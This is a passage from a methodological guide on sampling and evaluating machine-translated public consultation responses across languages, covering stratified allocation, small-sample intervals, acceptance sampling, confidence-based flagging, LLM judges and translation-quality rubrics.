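| Filipino (8%) | 75 items: 4% to 16% | 89 items: 4% to 15% | 120 items: 5% to 14% |
| Hausa (20%) | 30 items: 10% to 37% | 52 items: 11% to 31% | 120 items: 15% to 27% |
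| Quechua (40%) | 7 items: 16% to 74% | 15 items: 21% to 63% | 100 items: 40%, no sampling error |
| All five together (4.75%) | ± 1.6 points | ± 1.5 points | ± 1.8 points |

The overall rate loses surprisingly little precision under equal allocation, only about 0.2 points compared with proportional allocation (bottom row). Equal allocation also narrows the Hausa interval from 27 points to 12 and lets the ministry draw a definite conclusion about Quechua. For this consultation it looks like the better choice, although the overall rate must then be weighted to correct for oversampling small languages.

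Taking fewer Spanish items adds little to the overall margin here because Spanish has so few errors. If the pipeline misread 20% of the Spanish responses, the overall margin would be about 2.6 points under proportional allocation and 3.7 under equal allocation. *Stratification*, a chapter of an online textbook on survey sampling, suggests that organisers who need both kinds of figure divide part of the sample equally and the rest proportionally. If the ministry allocates half its items each way, it reads 210 Spanish, 154 Arabic, 97 Filipino, 75 Hausa and 64 Quechua. The overall margin is then 1.5 points, slightly better than under purely proportional allocation, because the extra items go to the languages with the highest error rates. The Hausa interval is 13% to 29%.

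Published audits use both approaches. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual question-answering test, had a language model judge 120 translated passages, questions and answers in each of 23 languages, which the paper says is no substitute for certification by bilingual people. *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual test of AI agents, used proportional allocation. Human reviewers read about 2,000 items, a quarter of each language, and the paper gives a margin of error of at most 2.2 points for all the languages together. The margin for a single language is much wider. With about a dozen languages, reviewers read fewer than 200 items in a typical one, for which the same formula gives a margin of around 7 points.

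### The trouble with Neyman allocation

Neyman allocation is mathematically the best rule for estimating the overall rate, and several recent papers on evaluating language models build on it. The gain is often modest, and according to *Stratification*, survey organisations often prefer proportional allocation for that reason. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared the rules on exam questions grouped by how uncertain a smaller model was about them. Proportional allocation cut the mean squared error to 91.4% of its level under plain random sampling, equal allocation cut it to 90.9%, and a version of Neyman allocation based on estimated variability cut it to 83.7%. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), fitting the sample to each group saved up to 12.9% of the human reviews. The largest saving came when a model predicted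 human ratings far better in one group than in another.

The bigger difficulty is that the rule needs the error rates that the review is supposed to discover. For this reason, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses true Neyman allocation only as a theoretical yardstick. Estimating the rates from a small pilot can backfire. If reviewers read 20 Spanish items and the true error rate is 2%, there's a two-thirds chance that they find no errors. The formula would then assign no further items to Spanish, which makes up half of the 8,000 responses. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than splitting the sample evenly. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes updating the allocation as results come in, which works if reviewers can take items in batches and someone is available to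 run the software.

Rough guesses at the error rates are safer than a tiny pilot, provided that none of them is close to zero. The ministry's guesses were wrong for Spanish, Arabic and Quechua, but using the true rates would only have narrowed the overall margin from 1.48 points to 1.46. It is harder to fix the fact that the rule is optimal for only one measurement at a time. An allocation designed to measure wrong themes may work badly for measuring lost anger, so a ministry that reviews both has to choose which to prioritize.

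### Intervals for small samples

Many introductory courses teach the Wald interval, which is the sample rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the rate in the sample and n the number of items. It is unreliable for small samples with few or no errors, which are the cases where native-speaker review needs it. Suppose reviewers read 7 Quechua items and find no errors. The formula gives 0% plus or minus 0, which would mean the pipeline makes no errors, but seven items are too few to show that.

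Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the Wald interval misbehaves much more widely than textbooks admit, and recommended the Wilson interval as one of two options for small samples. With z = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For no errors in 7 items, this gives 0% to 35%, a much more realistic range for so few responses. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, also reject the Wald interval but prefer an exact one, computed directly from the probabilities of each possible number of errors. An exact interval tends to be too wide. For the same 7 items, the version that ignores population size gives 0% to 41%. Either method is fine if the ministry names it beforehand and uses it for every language.

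Klie and colleagues also give figures for a batch of 1,000, the size of the Filipino group. An estimated error rate of 5% has a margin of about 4 points with a sample of 100, and 2.75 points with a sample of 200. They consider estimates from the smaller samples too imprecise to be useful. That judgment seems severe for a ministry deciding whether Hausa's error rate is 5% or 20%, but it's fair for one that wants to tell 5% from 8%.

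### When the sample is a large part of the whole

The required sample grows much more slowly than the number of responses. For a margin of about 5 points around an expected error rate of 10%, the ministry needs to review 134 of the 4,000 Spanish responses, and it would need to review 139 if there were four million.

Small populations are different, because the sample soon covers much of what there is to know. The finite-population correction multiplies the margin of error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). For 120 of 4,000 Spanish responses that is 0.985, which nobody would notice. For 120 of 400 Hausa responses it is 0.84. The intervals in the table include this correction. (In the Wilson formula, a good approximation is to replace n with n ÷ (1 − n/N).) To plan a sample, first compute the size for an unlimited population,

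n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

and then divide it by 1 + (n₀ − 1)/N. With the same target as before, Hausa needs 103 items and Quechua 59. But a 10% error rate is optimistic for Quechua. If the ministry expects 30%, it needs 77 of the 100 responses, and by then it may as well read the other 23.

The correction applies only to claims about these 100 responses. If the ministry wants to know how the pipeline would treat Quechua speakers in its next consultation, the responses are a sample, and finding 40 errors gives an interval of 31% to 50%, even though reviewers read all of them. It helps to decide which claim the report will make before choosing the formula.

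These calculations assume that the ministry draws responses one by one from the full list. Picking six clinics and reading 20 Hausa responses from each would be easier but less informative, because people at the same clinic tend to have the same complaint, perhaps in words suggested by the same helper. The United Nations' *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* says such clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate by roughly 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items per cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. With 20 items per clinic and a ρ of only 0.05, the result is 1.95, so the 120 items provide about as much information as 62 independent ones. The same problem arises if reviewers judge single sentences and the ministry counts each as a separate item. A misread first sentence often causes errors in the second, so the whole response is the safer unit.

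An organiser can also work backwards from the precision it wants. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012), from Statistics Canada, sets a tolerance for every stratum and another for the overall figure, then searches for the smallest total sample that meets them all. Even a spreadsheet version is useful before the budget is fixed, because it may show that the organiser can't afford to promise a separate report on every language.

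### Detecting a difference between two languages

Comparing two languages takes more items than describing either one, because both rates are uncertain. A standard formula for the number needed in each language is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

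| Comparison, with invented true rates | Items needed in each language |
|---|---|
| Spanish 2%, Arabic 4% | about 1,140 |
| Arabic 4%, Filipino 8% | about 550 |
| Filipino 8%, Hausa 20% | about 130 |
| Hausa 20%, Quechua 40% | about 80 |

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items to review. If the ministry only wants to compare these particular responses, the finite-population correction reduces the figure in the second row to about 380 and the figure in the third to about 100.

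With 120 items in each language, the ministry has a good chance of showing that the pipeline's error rate is higher for Hausa speakers than for Filipino speakers. It has only about a 28% chance of showing that the rate is higher for Filipino speakers than for Arabic speakers, even though the Filipino rate is twice as high. If the test finds no significant difference between Filipino and Arabic, the ministry should publish the interval for the difference, which would run from Filipino being about 2 points better to about 10 points worse. It shouldn't write that the two languages have the same error rate.

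Comparing every pair of five languages takes ten tests. If each test has a 5% risk of a false positive and no real differences exist, an organiser would report, on average, one false difference every two reviews. Comparing each language only with the English control takes five tests, and these are the comparisons most people will ask about anyway. The control then also needs about 120 items.

### Passing or failing a language

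Before publishing the summary, the ministry may only want to know whether the Filipino output is good enough to use or should be translated again. It doesn't need to estimate a rate for that. It can use acceptance sampling, in which inspectors read a sample from a batch and accept the whole batch if the number of errors is at or below a threshold.

The simplest test allows no errors in the sample. If 5% of a large batch is wrong, the chance that 59 random items are all correct is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. So 59 items without an error are good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. Smaller groups need fewer items, and for 100 Quechua responses, 45 without an error are enough.

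A pipeline that misreads only 2% of responses has a 70% chance of failing this test, because a single error in 59 items is enough. Allowing one error in 93 items, or two in 124, gives the same protection against accepting a bad batch and passes more good ones.

Klie and colleagues, who brought the method from manufacturing to data annotation, plan for both mistakes. The organiser chooses an acceptable error rate and a higher one it would not tolerate. It then sets the producer's risk (the chance of rejecting a good batch) and the consumer's risk (the chance of accepting a bad one). The software looks for the smallest sample and threshold that satisfy all four choices.

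Reading in two rounds can save work. For a batch of 1,000, with 2% as acceptable and 5% as intolerable, one of their plans starts with 144 items. The inspector accepts the batch if there are 3 errors or fewer and rejects it if there are more than 9. Anything in between means reading another 144 and rejecting if the total exceeds 9. (This plan accepts a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%, which is lenient.)

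In sequential sampling, reviewers check after every item whether they can stop. Klie and colleagues simulated it on CoNLL 2003, a dataset in which people had marked names in sentences and 6.4% of the sentences contained errors. Under a strict plan, with 3% as the intolerable rate, sequential sampling needed 92 sentences on average to reach a decision, compared with 585 for a single sample. On a dataset of film reviews with 2% errors, between the acceptable 1% and the intolerable 3%, it needed 462 compared with 682. The savings are largest when the error rate is clearly acceptable or clearly intolerable. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, 2024) recommends this kind of quality control for very small translation samples, starting from a single sentence. For a language with a handful of responses, though, it's simpler to read them all.

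A pass means that a batch with 5% errors or more would rarely have passed. It is commonly misread as meaning there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 5%. A pass also gives no useful estimate of the error rate and doesn't support comparisons between languages.

### The SEATauBench audit

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of acceptance sampling by native speakers. It tests AI agents on customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. A language model translated the material from English into Indonesian, Thai, Filipino, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, and at least one native speaker per language checked part of the translation. The sampling problem is much the same for public input, although public input is very different from software instructions.

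Each language had about 1,280 units, each made up of one distinct English text and its translation. Reviewers had to judge a random sample of 90 or 91 units and could also judge extra rows. They marked each unit as fine or as having a minor issue or a major issue, where a major issue was one that could change the correct action or result.

The threshold c is the largest number that satisfies

P(X ≤ c) = Σ C(D, x) × C(N − D, n − x) ÷ C(N, n) ≤ 0.05, summing from x = 0 to c

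Here N is the number of units, n is the number reviewed, D is 5% of N rounded up, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 5% of the units had major issues, a random sample of n would contain c or fewer of them no more than 5% of the time. This probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the finite population.

| Language | Major issues in the required random sample | All units reviewed | Major issues in all of them | Published threshold |
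|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0 of 91 | 254 | 2 | 7 |
| Thai | 0 of 90 | 200 | 0 | 5 |
| Filipino | 0 of 91 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| Vietnamese | 0 of 90 | 167 | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese | 1 of 90 | 200 | 1 | 5 |

Nguyen and colleagues later pooled the extra rows with the rest and recalculated the thresholds for the larger totals. All five languages passed, but the formula only holds for a random sample, and the extra rows weren't one. Some were a random supplement, while others were added to cover more kinds of text or came from earlier reviews. Reviewers could also skip the extra rows, and in three languages they skipped some. They had been told in the instructions that findings in these optional rows would not affect the statistical result.

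Pooling would have been an improvement if all the extra rows had been random. With about 90 items the threshold is 1, and a translation with major issues in 2% of items would pass less than half the time. With 254 items and a threshold of 7, it would pass almost nine times in ten, with equally strong protection against a bad translation. If the extra rows are chosen some other way, easy rows can dilute the difficult ones. Five major issues in the random sample of 91 would suggest an error rate of more than 5%, but the language would still pass if the other 163 rows had none.

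Something close to this may have happened in Indonesian. Reviewers originally rated five findings as major, apparently in the random sample. Adjudicators then downgraded one to minor and accepted the other four translations, because the software deliberately displays those values in Indonesian and converts them back. Their reasons seem good, but under the original ratings Indonesian would have failed on its random sample, with 5 major issues against a threshold of 1, and passed on the pooled count, with 7 against a threshold of 7.

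Pooling did not change the result. By the same formula, the threshold for the random samples alone is 1 in every language, and no language exceeded it, though Chinese was at the limit. The paper prints the two sets of rows separately, so anyone can redo the calculation, and it calls for more random sampling. A ministry can avoid the problem by fixing the sample and threshold before the review starts and by keeping extra rows out of the test.

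The audit would need two changes for public input. It counts each distinct text once, however often it appears, which makes sense for a product name but would reduce 300 copies of a campaign letter to one response. The reviewers' guide also lists an unsuitable level of formality as a minor issue, but in a consultation, a translation that makes an angry patient sound polite can change the finding. The Filipino reviewers found 24 minor issues and no major ones in their random sample, so classifying more issues as major could have changed the verdict.

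### When a language label is too coarse

The calculations so far use a single error rate for all Arabic responses. Suppose that 2,000 of the 2,500 Arabic responses are close to the standard written language and the pipeline misreads 2% of them, while 500 are in Moroccan dialect and it misreads 12%. That makes 40 errors plus 60, or 4% overall, the same rate as in the table. A sample of 120 would contain about 24 Moroccan responses. If 3 of them were wrong, the interval for the dialect would run from 4% to 31%, so reviewers could easily miss that the pipeline's error rate is six times higher for Moroccan dialect.

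The ministry could make Moroccan Arabic its own stratum, much as Pew treated Spanish in Spain and Spanish in the United States separately. This is worth doing if the ministry has reason to expect a different error rate and would act on the result, for instance by using another translation model for those responses. It would also need to sort every response by dialect before drawing the sample, and to have reviewers who know Moroccan Arabic.

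Responses are easiest to sort by script. Some people write Arabic in Latin letters, with digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks, and Hausa has both a Latin and an Arabic script. Software can separate these in seconds, and a model trained mostly on one script may well do worse on the other. Sorting by dialect is harder because short responses often contain nothing distinctive, and automatic dialect detection may struggle with the same responses that the translation model gets wrong. Quechua is an extreme case, since speakers of some varieties have trouble understanding one another. With only 100 Quechua responses, though, the ministry is reading them all and can ask reviewers to record the variety.

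Code-switching, or mixing languages within a response, occurs across the language groups. The Filipino patient could as naturally have written *nag-complain* as *nagreklamo*. Language models also mix languages. In the fully translated version of SEATauBench, agents working in Filipino used English in 8% of their turns on average, while agents in the other four languages mostly stayed within one language. Mixed text isn't necessarily harder to translate, and an English word may even help the model. The risk is greater when a Spanish response contains a few Quechua words and the pipeline treats them as spelling mistakes.

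Survey statisticians distinguish strata, which organise the sampling, from domains, which are any groups that get their own estimate. The United Nations handbook notes that domains cutting across strata are harder to handle, and advises keeping the number of domains moderate. For code-switching, it is usually practical to have reviewers tag it as they go and to publish a separate figure only if enough tagged items turn up. The same works for dialects that nobody can identify in advance. If the first 60 Arabic items include a dozen in Moroccan dialect with several errors among them, the ministry can draw an additional sample from the responses most likely to be Moroccan and analyse it separately from the original 120.

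Each new stratum leaves fewer items for the others. Splitting the 120 Arabic items among six dialects gives each one only 20, and 2 errors in 20 produce an interval of 3% to 30% for the error rate. It would be much better to spend the money on 100 items from one dialect that the ministry has good reason to worry about.

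## Whether to sample by topic and by model confidence

Errors may still be unevenly spread within a single language or dialect. The pipeline might handle Filipino comments about waiting times well but those about religion badly. Software may also be able to flag the outputs most likely to be wrong. Choosing items by topic or model confidence can help reviewers find more mistakes, but it can also distort the estimated error rate.

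### Why errors cluster by subject

Some subjects depend on words with no neutral English equivalent. Arabic speakers often call a person killed in a conflict *shahid*. "Martyr" can sound like a political statement to an English reader, while "victim" loses the religious meaning. *Inshallah* ("God willing") can be a promise, a hope or a polite way of saying that something won't happen. The names of local institutions cause more ordinary mistakes. In Peru a *posta* can be a small clinic, but a model might take it for something to do with the mail. Refusals to answer are hard to interpret because they are so short. Pew's staff, for example, had to decide whether "none" expressed despair or meant that the person had skipped the question.

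Opinions may generally be harder to translate than facts. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) shows how translation can shift the overall sentiment of a text. Machine translation, unlike human translation, also narrowed the range of meanings, particularly for words that express knowledge or certainty. A ministry asking whether people trust an AI assistant needs those words translated accurately.

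*Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) compared how well five open models translate European Parliament speeches by members of different political groups. The models translated 23,386 sentences from 2011, each available in 21 languages, in all 420 directions. Lerner and Yvon scored the results with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the official translation, and COMET, a trained model that predicts human ratings.

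Scores from different language pairs aren't comparable, so the study ranked the eight political groups within each pair. The worst-translated group got 0 points and the best got 7, so a fair model would give every group an average of 3.5. The European United Left/Nordic Green Left averaged between 0.34 and 1.41, depending on the model and metric, while the centre-right European People's Party averaged between 4.41 and 6.72. Members who belonged to no group also scored low.

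To check whether the left group simply talks about harder subjects, Lerner and Yvon used the parliamentary committee linked to each speech as a proxy for its topic. Topic and party each had an independent effect in most language pairs.

The ranking makes these differences look larger than they are, because it doesn't show how far apart the groups' scores were. When the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, translated into English, average BLEU scores ran from 39.8 for the left group to 41.6 for the Socialists and Democrats, a gap of less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. Across source languages, the same model's scores ran from 33.2 for Lithuanian to 48.7 for Spanish and Romanian. Scores varied far more by language than by party, which is a good reason to stratify by language first. All these scores are automatic, and the researchers want human judgments on a smaller scale before anyone acts on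 the scores.

The quality of theme mapping also varies by question, even without translation. In the Department for Transport's blind test, F1 ranged from 0.62 on one question to 0.90 on another, although the department attributes part of this gap to differences in the human coding.

### Strata without tiny cells

Dividing each language's sample by theme leaves few items per theme. With 15 themes and 120 Filipino items, each theme would get 8 if all were equally common. A theme that appears in 2% or 3% of responses would get about three, which is too few to estimate anything.

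Two broad groups per language are usually enough. The sensitive group contains responses that mention religion, politics or local institutions, or that decline to answer, and the other group contains everything else. A response with several themes goes into the sensitive group if any of them qualifies, so every response belongs to exactly one group. If 200 of the 1,000 Filipino responses are in the sensitive group, the ministry might review 50 of them and 70 of the other 800.

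The ministry can avoid quotas by sorting the Filipino responses by main theme, picking a random starting point among the first eight, and taking every eighth response after that. The resulting 125 items cover the themes roughly in proportion, and every response has the same chance of selection. This method can't give extra attention to a difficult topic, but it keeps the sample from missing one by chance.

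To find out whether a topic causes errors, the ministry can combine the evidence from all the languages. Eight items about religion in one language provide little evidence, but eight from each of five languages make 40, which the ministry can compare with items on other topics in the same languages.

### Why the machine's own themes make poor strata

The easiest way to sort responses by topic is to use the themes the pipeline has already assigned. But the responses it misread are the most likely to be under the wrong theme. For example, the Filipino patient's complaint that the chatbot didn't understand them is under "Leave the decision to health officials". A reviewer who reads everything under a theme can spot responses like this that don't belong there, but can't find those that are missing, such as privacy complaints that the pipeline didn't put under "Privacy".

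In the blind test of the UK transport tool, the human coders hadn't chosen about three in ten of the themes the tool assigned, and the tool missed about one in ten of the themes they had chosen. A stratum built from such labels contains many responses about other topics and lacks some that should be in it.

Wrong topic labels don't bias the estimated error rate for the language as a whole. Even if the ministry assigned responses to strata at random, the estimate would be sound as long as the ministry knew how many responses each stratum contained and how many it drew from each. But wrong labels make claims about a particular topic unreliable, such as "the pipeline misreads 12% of comments about religion", because the ministry doesn't know which comments are about religion.

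It is better to sample using information that doesn't come from the pipeline. Lerner and Yvon chose parliamentary committees to avoid relying on a topic model. In a consultation, this information can be the question number, region or type of respondent. A native speaker can also list difficult words in each language, such as *bahala* or *inshallah*, for software to find in the original responses. For results published by topic, the ministry can use the themes that reviewers chose before they saw the machine's answer.

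### How doubtful items distort the error rate

Model confidence here means any automatic signal of how likely an output is to be right. It could be the probability a model assigns to its own words, how much several models disagree, or a quality-estimation score, which rates a translation without comparing it to a human one.

In an invented example, software flags 100 of the 1,000 Filipino responses as doubtful. Reviewers read 60 flagged and 60 unflagged responses, chosen at random within each group, and find 18 errors among the flagged responses and 3 among the others. That is 21 errors in 120 responses, or 17.5%, but publishing this figure would be a mistake because flagged responses make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the Filipino responses.

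The error rate is 30% among the 100 flagged responses and 5% among the 900 unflagged ones, which implies about 30 and 45 errors respectively. The total is about 75 errors in 1,000 responses, or 7.5%.

Inverse-probability weighting does the same calculation for any number of groups:

error rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

N is the number of responses in the language, and the sum runs over the reviewed items. For each item, y is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right, and π is the item's chance of selection. Flagged responses each had a 60 in 100 chance, so an error in one counts as 1.67 errors. Unflagged responses each had a 60 in 900 chance, so an error in one counts as 15.

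The few errors among unflagged responses therefore have a large effect on the estimate. If reviewers had found two instead of three, the estimate would be 6%, and with four it would be 9%. The formula also can't correct a review that skips unflagged responses, because the sample would contain no information about them.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) shows how large the correction can be. Three models translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. Metzger ranked the resulting 46,479 translations by a risk score and had a panel of stronger models check 3,000 of them: the 500 riskiest, plus 500 from each of five lower-risk groups. The panel found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, but the weighted rate for all the translations was 2.9%.

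The risk score worked well for the 500 translations it ranked riskiest, 28% of which had major errors. But by the weighted estimates, those 500 contained only about a tenth of all major errors. More than a third were in the 60% of translations ranked safest.

### Token probabilities and calibration

Oversampling low-confidence items helps only if the model's confidence tends to be lower for wrong outputs than for correct ones. The Department for Transport expected this pattern when its tool assigned themes wrongly, so it examined token probabilities, the probabilities a language model gives to each piece of text it writes. These were close to 100% for every yes-or-no theme decision the department tested, even those that reviewers judged wrong.

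The department's explanation is that the number measures how confident the model is in writing "True" after a particular prompt, not how likely the theme is to be right. These probabilities would have given a ministry almost no basis for ranking its responses.

In other tasks, model confidence gives some indication of accuracy, but often a weaker one in low-resource languages, for which models have had little text to learn from. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested several open models on a multilingual exam. For Qwen 2.5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 27 percentage points in low-resource languages and 17 in high-resource ones.

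For choosing which items to review, it matters more whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. With Qwen 2.5, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time in high-resource languages and 60% in low-resource languages. Guessing would give 50%. With Phi, the figures were 63% and 51%, so its confidence was practically useless in low-resource languages. DeepSeek's confidence was weak in both groups, at 58% and 57%.

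Training may be part of the cause. Developers usually tune a language model on examples of instructions and good answers, many of them in widely used languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found, on two tests covering 29 and 42 languages, that tuning on high-resource languages could make models much more confident in low-resource languages while improving their accuracy little or not at all. Label smoothing, a training technique, reduced the problem, but a ministry that buys access to a finished model can't apply it.

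Confident wording has a similar problem. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin, even though Mandarin is widely spoken. All these tests involved answering questions, so the exact figures may not apply to translation.

Confident errors are most dangerous in the languages a model handles worst. In the invented consultation, the pipeline misreads 80 of the 4,000 Spanish responses and 80 of the 400 Hausa responses. Suppose software flags the tenth of responses in each language with the lowest model confidence. In Spanish, low confidence helps identify errors, and the 400 flagged responses include 60 of the 80. In Hausa, it is no better than chance, so the 40 flagged responses include only 8 errors, leaving 72 among the 360 unflagged responses.

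A single confidence threshold for all languages could be worse still. If the model is overconfident in Hausa, very few Hausa responses will fall below the threshold, and the ministry may take the short list as a sign that the model handles Hausa well. It should instead rank responses by confidence within each language.

### Quality estimation and model judges

Quality-estimation systems and other automatic translation metrics have a mixed record. Metzger briefly tried a public version of COMETKiwi, a widely used quality-estimation system, and found its ranking of the Pali translations close to random. For Hausa, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found that Claude's translations ranked first on every automatic metric, but human evaluators preferred GPT-4o's. According to the same paper, COMET's scores for Fongbe, a language of Benin with even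 less training text, may have little to do with quality.

Automatic translation scores don't always become less reliable as training text gets scarcer. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared automatic scores with native speakers' ratings of 315 translations in each of three languages. The average correlation was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Bengali had the highest correlation even though it has the least training text of the three. But all three correlations are weak, and a ministry that used these scores to choose which translations to review would miss many bad ones.

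*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers far more languages, found the lowest correlations when both languages were low-resource. Correlations were hardly lower than usual when only one language was low-resource, as when a pipeline translates Hausa into English. But the metrics did not penalise translations into standard Arabic when the target was Egyptian Arabic, which suggests that they can fail to detect the wrong dialect.

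An organiser can also ask a language model to judge translations directly. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models on five tasks covering 25 languages. Each model was given reference answers, which should all have counted as correct, to see whether it reached the same verdict in every language. Agreement averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Combining several judges improved consistency, but larger models and multilingual training did not reliably help.

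Kappa probably makes these judges look less consistent than they were. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in one dataset and still scored only 0.14, because kappa heavily discounts agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same. The models are also old, but how researchers use such judges is a more lasting concern. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers, found a tendency to trust the verdicts too much, and classified only one paper as combining several judges.

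The most encouraging result for model judges comes from Metzger, who asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score translations from 0 to 100 without seeing a human translation. Reviewing the 10% with the worst scores would have caught 81.6% of the major errors in the 3,000-item sample.

But the same three models had also decided which translations contained major errors, that time with a human translation for reference. The scores may therefore have done well partly because they were tested against the same models' judgments. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also labelled 500 translations, and against those labels the scores were still the best of the signals tested. The human translation is also freely available online, so it may have been in the models' training data, unlike a new complaint in Hausa.

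Judges from the same class as the translating models did clearly worse. This makes it hard for a ministry to choose a translation model, because if it uses the strongest one available, it has no stronger model to use as a judge.

Simpler signals caught fewer errors but still helped. Reviewing the 20% of passages with the rarest, least formulaic wording would have caught about 49% of major errors, and reviewing the 20% of translations that differed most from the other models' versions would have caught 41%, compared with 20% for random selection. Combining the two signals raised the figure to 61%, or 55% on passages held back from the tuning. Even then, only about one in eleven of the selected translations had a major error, so reviewers would spend most of their time on acceptable ones.

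### An audit of 1,022 flagged cases

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, checked both flagged and unflagged cases. They tested whether 20 models could follow instructions in one language, use material in another and answer in a third, with every combination of English, Spanish and Chinese. An automatic system scored the 48,600 answers for meaning, language and format. Human annotators then checked its scores on 1,022 answers that the researchers had flagged as borderline and 300 routine ones.

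The annotators overruled 18.2% of the scores in the flagged cases and 7.3% in the unflagged ones. The flags helped, since flagged scores were two and a half times as likely to be wrong. But if the 300 were typical and less than about 28% of all the answers were borderline, most of the wrong scores were in unflagged answers.

The paper sensibly reports the two groups separately, because the pooled error rate of 15.7% depends mainly on how many of each the annotators checked. All three languages have plenty of training text, so the audit doesn't show whether similar flags would work in Hausa.

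### Choosing items to rank models

Research on choosing items for human evaluation often has a different goal. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) looked for ways to rank translation models with fewer human ratings in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* One of their best methods chose items on which automatic metrics ranked the models in much the same order as they did across all items. It needed 71% as many items as random selection to produce an equally good ranking, while choosing the items on which the models' translations differed most needed 77%.

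These methods are useful for comparing two translation models before the consultation. They don't help estimate an error rate, because they tend to skip items that every model translates badly, which are little help in choosing the best model. A ministry needs its sample to include those items in their true proportion.

Zouhar and colleagues also advise against picking the items with the lowest automatic scores, even for ranking, partly because these items tend to take longer to check. Selection based on a metric that simply counted matching text was no better than random selection, and sometimes worse.

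### A default design

A sensible default is to stratify by language first, then review a random sample in each language plus a smaller targeted sample. With 120 reviews per language, the ministry could draw 90 responses at random and 30 more from those flagged as doubtful. Reviewers would still read all 100 Quechua responses, so Quechua needs no sampling.

The table compares this default with two alternatives for Filipino. It shows results for the earlier invented error rates (30% among flagged responses and 5% among the rest) and for a useless flag, where both groups have an error rate of 7.5%. The margins for the weighted error rate are at approximately the 95% level, in percentage points.

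| How the ministry uses 120 Filipino reviews | Useful flag: errors found | Useful flag: margin | Useless flag: errors found | Useless flag: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 at random | 9 | ± 4.4 | 9 | ± 4.4 |
| 60 flagged, 60 unflagged | 21 | ± 4.9 | 9 | ± 5.8 |
| 90 at random, then 30 more flagged | 16 | ± 4.2 | 9 | ± 5.0 |

If the flag works, the default finds almost twice as many errors as a purely random sample and estimates the rate slightly more precisely. If the flag is useless, the default loses some precision, but less than an even split would.

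The default's margins assume that the ministry weights all 120 items together. The random core includes about 9 flagged responses on average, so the full sample has about 39 flagged and 81 unflagged. The ministry weights these to represent the 100 flagged and 900 unflagged responses. This weighting is sound only if the ministry sets the flagging rule before the review and draws the extra items at random from the flagged group. Items that reviewers pick or search for themselves must still be left out of the error rate. The ministry can always calculate the rate from the random core alone, though the margin in the example widens to about 5.2 points.

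Topic can be part of the flagging rule instead of a separate set of strata. The software might flag a response if it contains a word from the native speaker's list or if two translation models assign it different themes. The ministry can also sort the list by question or theme before drawing the core, so the core covers the full range of subjects.

Reviewers shouldn't know which items the software flagged, because a warning could make them stricter with those items. The ministry should mix all the items into one queue and reveal the flags only after the reviewers have finished. It can then compare the error rates of flagged and unflagged items in each language. If the error rate for flagged Hausa responses is no higher than for unflagged ones, the ministry should drop the flag for Hausa in its next consultation and choose all the items at random.

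## A rubric for meaning preservation

In the third step of the protocol, the reviewer opens the translation and decides whether it preserves the meaning. Without more guidance, a strict reviewer may object to a stiff phrase while a lenient one accepts any translation on the right subject. A rubric defines what to look for and how serious each problem is. Researchers who evaluate machine translation have worked on a similar problem for decades, and the ministry can borrow much from their schemes. But those schemes measure translation quality, which isn't quite the same as whether the ministry will count someone's opinion correctly.

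### Four ways to score a translation

In direct assessment, the simplest method, an annotator compares the translation with the source and scores it from 0 to 100, usually with a slider, and the organisers average the scores. Any competent bilingual can do this, but two people may mean quite different things by 70. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) also cites earlier work suggesting that the scores reflect fluency more than accuracy.

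Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark every stretch of the translation that contains an error. They give each error a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and rate it major or minor. The usual score is

MQM score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

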